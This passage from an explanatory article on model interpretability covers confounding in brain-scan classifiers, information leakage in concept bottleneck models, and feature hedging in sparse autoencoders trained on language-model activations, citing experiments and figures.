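The researchers tested the method on brain scans from the UK Biobank, which they resampled so that age became misleadingly linked to alcohol use in the training data. On test data without that link, the AUC of an ordinary network fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Including age recovered most of the loss, but only when the method's two stages used separate cases. Because the researchers had created the confounding, they knew which variable to include. The method can't correct for a variable that nobody recorded, and it corrects only partly for one measured with error. The more exactly the image reveals the confounding variable, the more data the method needs. If the image reveals it perfectly, no amount of data can separate the two effects.

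### When do the records run out?

Tests on existing records can show that a model fits badly or that the data don't determine a relationship, but they can't distinguish between two causal explanations that would have produced the same records. For example, a table without treatment information could look the same whether asthma protects patients or is dangerous but hospitals compensate with better care, no matter how many rows the table has.

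Random assignment could settle such a question, but it isn't always possible. Wang and colleagues call for causal experiments to find out whether patients over 100 really have a lower risk, but researchers can't randomly assign age. At most, they could record treatment in detail and compare old and very old patients who received the same care. This comparison would rely on knowledge of how doctors choose treatments and on the assumption that the researchers had recorded everything that matters.

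Choosing which features to hold fixed also requires causal knowledge. The homeowner who splits a bedroom needs only the bedroom term. If she builds an extension with a new bedroom, the floor area grows too, and she needs both terms. If sex affects the brain and the brain affects drinking, Pfeuffer and colleagues can either keep that indirect effect in the image's contribution or remove it, depending on the purpose of the study. The data are the same either way, and accuracy doesn't show which comparison the homeowner or the researcher needs.

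## Can the same faults be found in models of images and text?

The tests described so far need features that are meaningful on their own, such as age or floor area. A network receives a photograph as thousands of pixel values, and no expert can say how a single pixel should affect the prediction. A word means more than a pixel, but its effect depends on the words around it.

Additive models of raw images also predict poorly. Enouen and Liu adapted an image network to add up separate contributions from patches of each photograph. It identified the correct bird species out of 200 in 33.2 percent of cases, compared with 65.0 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap doesn't show how much of the interaction between regions is redundancy. They demonstrated redundancy only in tabular data on forest plots, where soil type and altitude overlap.

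Someone therefore has to build readable variables first. In a concept bottleneck model, people name the variables in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate variables inside a trained network, and people name them afterwards.

### How a concept bottleneck works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) divides a model into two parts, written f(g(x)). The first, g, is a network that turns an image x into a score for each named concept. The second, f, predicts the label from those scores alone. For an X-ray, one concept might be the presence of bone spurs, and the label might be the severity of arthritis. If f is linear, a doctor can read one weight per concept, as in a linear regression. A doctor who sees that the model missed a bone spur can also correct that score, which researchers call an intervention, and get a new prediction.

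Developers can train the two parts separately or jointly. Joint training minimises the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training image, but according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), networks trained to match images with text have removed that requirement.

### Leakage

A concept score is usually a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or no, and this extra information is called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested for it on handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the images. The true label for both concepts was then always "no", which could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a network given only the two scores got 69 percent right, compared with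 50 percent for guessing. Each score depends on where an image lies relative to g's boundary for that concept, and that position differs between the remaining digits.

In another of their experiments, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was positive when at least two were present. The model received concept labels for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the label, and otherwise it depends on the third. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is therefore 75 percent, with an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, when it should have been 0.5 because the concepts are independent. Someone reading f would see weights on only two concepts and could not tell from them that the scores also carried information about the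 third.

So leakage can occur without any correlation between concepts, but correlation gives g an easy shortcut. Suppose an image shows two quantities with the usual correlation of 0.99, and g outputs 0.99 times the first as its score for the second. This score would account for 98 percent of the second quantity's variance, so it would do very well in testing. But it would not change if someone edited only the second quantity in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post hoc explanations to trace concept scores back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. This finding is consistent with the shortcut, although post hoc explanations have faults of their own.

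Leakage can make an intervention dangerous. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread is not one of the model's concepts, so the model may store that information in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

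### Equal accuracy, different leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For each concept, the concepts-task leakage score is

(I(score, label) − I(true concept, label)) / H(label)

where I is mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the label. Negative values count as zero. A similar score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more two concept scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

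They then compared pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. The last column shows how far accuracy falls below that of a separately trained f when both receive the true concepts.

| Synthetic data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Table of numbers | Log odds, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
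| Images of 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Images of 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The two models of 3D shapes look identical on any ordinary test, but the second would lose about two thirds of its accuracy if a person gave both models perfect information about every concept. This is strong evidence that an image model can also have a wrong relationship that can't be seen from its test accuracy, although the images are artificial and Parisini and colleagues chose the pairs to demonstrate this.

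The leakage scores also predict this shortfall, but apparently less well when concepts are more strongly related. Across models, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the shortfall was 0.75 to 0.84 on three synthetic datasets with weakly related concepts, and 0.54 to 0.79 on versions with more strongly related ones. It was 0.72 on photographs of birds and 0.49 on images of skin lesions.

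A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed leakage scores for four designs, with one training run each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores low because it predicts the label directly from the image, so its concepts need not carry any extra information, but they also reveal little about the prediction.

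### Remedies and a dispute

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that this brought accuracy back to about 50 percent on data where the concepts carry no information about the label. Rounding is less effective with many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 meaningless concepts by cutting the space of digit images at random. A network given only the rounded values still classified digits as odd or even with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for the unrounded scores.

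Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated doesn't work either. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the representations of the others, partly because uncorrelated representations can still depend on each other nonlinearly. The concurvity penalty also misses this kind of dependence.

Newer methods limit the surplus information during training. The "minimal" models of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) include a component that predicts each concept's internal representation from the true concept alone, so training can discourage anything in the representation that the concept does not explain. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises information about the image in the concept scores while preserving information about the label. It reports higher accuracy and much less leakage on three image benchmarks. However,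 it measured leakage with two older scores that Parisini and colleagues consider unreliable. Their reason is that both scores are well above zero even for models with rounded, separately trained concepts, which they regard as free of leakage by construction.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects to the goal of removing leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage therefore loses accuracy. He calls leakage benign if it supplies only the information the concepts lack and an intervention can still change each concept separately. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises label errors when every concept is set to its true value.

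He tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for a model designed not to leak, and both predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' final layers. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two leak-free models with different random seeds (4.5). Without the extra loss term, they shared only 2.0.

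This is good evidence that the two models rely mainly on the same concepts. It is weaker evidence that the final layer fully explains the model's predictions, because the gain of 26 points presumably comes largely from the 500 unlabelled units. These units hardly appear among the largest weights, but many small weights can add up to a large effect. The leak-free model is also an imperfect standard, since it may divide an effect wrongly among correlated concepts.

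Much of the disagreement is about what people need from the model. A doctor who wants an accurate model that responds sensibly to corrections could reasonably accept benign leakage, but an auditor who must know every reason for a decision could not. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts leakage about the label if it is well controlled, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

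### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, uses 2,304 of them at each layer. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the list as a sum:

activations ≈ b + s1·d1 + s2·d2 + … + sL·dL

Here b is a constant, each d is a learned direction in the space of activations, and each s is the strength of that direction in the current text. Training makes the sum close to the original activations while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A latent is a direction together with its strength. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts where its strength is highest.

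The formula resembles an additive model, but it reconstructs activations instead of predicting an outcome. An error in the formula misdescribes what the language model represents without necessarily changing the model's behavior.

### Feature hedging

Researchers hope that each latent matches one underlying signal, such as "this text is in French". (They call these signals features, although they are not input columns.) *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this matching fails when there are fewer latents than signals and the signals are correlated. The latents then absorb parts of the signals that have no latent of their own.

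The toy model has two signals at right angles, each either on or off, and an autoencoder with a single latent. The first signal is on in 25 percent of cases.

| When the second signal is on | What the latent learns | Does a stronger sparsity penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often with or without the first | The first signal only | Not needed |
| Only with the first | The first plus about a quarter of the second | No |
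| More often with the first (20% against 10%) | The first plus part of the second | Yes, if strong enough |
| Less often with the first (10% against 20%) | The first minus part of the second | No |

Mixing two signals in one latent can lower its average error. Suppose the first signal is on alone in 30 percent of cases, both are on in 10 percent, and neither is on in the rest. A latent that matches the first signal exactly makes no error when that signal is alone and an error of 1 when both are on, for an average of 0.10. If the latent's direction also includes 30 percent as much of the second signal, the error rises to 0.08 when the first signal is alone but falls to 0.45 when both are on. The average is then 0.07, so training pushes the latent toward the mixture.

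This has the same cause as the weight of 1.99 that x1 gets when an analyst removes x2 and refits the model. In both cases, the model has no term for one variable and assigns its effect to a correlated one. The fault in the rival model 3x1 − x2 has a different cause. That model has a term for both features, but the data barely determine how to divide the effect between them.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder two latents, it recovered both signals in the two correlated settings they retested. But the correlations were only about 0.13 and −0.11, so the result doesn't show that an autoencoder with enough latents could separate signals with a correlation of 0.99.

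### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true signals in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly:

1. Train an autoencoder on 250 million tokens of text.
2. Make a copy with 64 additional latents, and train both versions on another 250 million tokens.
3. Measure how far the original latents differ between the two versions along the 64 new directions.
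4. Subtract the difference along 64 random directions.

If an old latent had absorbed part of a signal, it should lose that part once the signal has its own latent. On Gemma-2-2b, the measure was much higher for narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

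These results fit the theory, but the comparison with random directions is a weak test. Language-model activations don't spread evenly over all directions, so old latents may change more along learned directions than along random ones for reasons unrelated to the theory. The trend with width is more convincing than the measure never reaching zero.

As a remedy, Chanin and colleagues modified the matryoshka autoencoder, which has nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the activations. The nesting is meant to prevent absorption, in which a general latent fails to respond to specific cases. For example, a latent for US cities does not respond to New York because New York has its own latent. But the small inner groups are narrow autoencoders, so they hedge more. The modified version gives these groups less weight in training, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel.

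On Gemma-2-2b, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder on several benchmarks. Higher weights did better on one benchmark for removing spurious concepts, and Chanin and colleagues can't fully explain why. The remedy relies on two errors offsetting each other. In a toy model where specific signals had different frequencies, no single weight cancelled the errors for all of them.

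A later paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), points to a second cause. In its toy model, an autoencoder also mixes correlated signals when it is allowed too few active latents at a time. With an average of 1.8 active latents instead of the correct 2.0, the mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the signals were uncorrelated. A wider autoencoder would therefore not be enough to prevent mixing if its sparsity setting were wrong.

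*HiPACE* (2026) reports little hedging in latents for 50 families of words in Pythia-160m, another small language model. It compared the direction that activates a latent with the direction the latent adds to the sum, and found the two closely aligned. But according to Chanin and colleagues, hedging changes both directions in the same way, so a badly mixed latent could pass this check. The original evidence also needs replication, since it covers only models of one and two billion parameters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists the paper reporting it as a preprint without peer review.

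### Which tests still work?

If a concept bottleneck uses rounded concept scores and g predicts them accurately, its final layer f is an ordinary model of tabular data, and everything about correlated features applies to it. Its weights could offset each other as in 3x1 − x2 even if both leakage scores were zero, because those scores don't account for the weights in f. Since people can check the true value of each concept, an analyst can use the same tests, such as refitting f without one concept or looking for images in which two correlated concepts diverge.

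When these tests are applied to a sparse autoencoder, they have no fixed set of features to start from. A house's floor area is the same whatever model someone fits, but a latent's strength depends on the autoencoder, and a wider one may give a different value for the same text. An analyst could collect texts in which two latents diverge, but without independent labels they could not tell whether either latent represents a single signal.

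The leakage experiments show concept scores that carry the wrong information, and the hedging experiments show mixed directions. Neither shows offsetting, meaning large, opposite errors on two correlated concepts, in a trained model of photographs or text. Such errors are likely wherever someone fits a final layer to strongly correlated concepts with limited data, but none of these studies measured how often they occur or whether readers would notice them.
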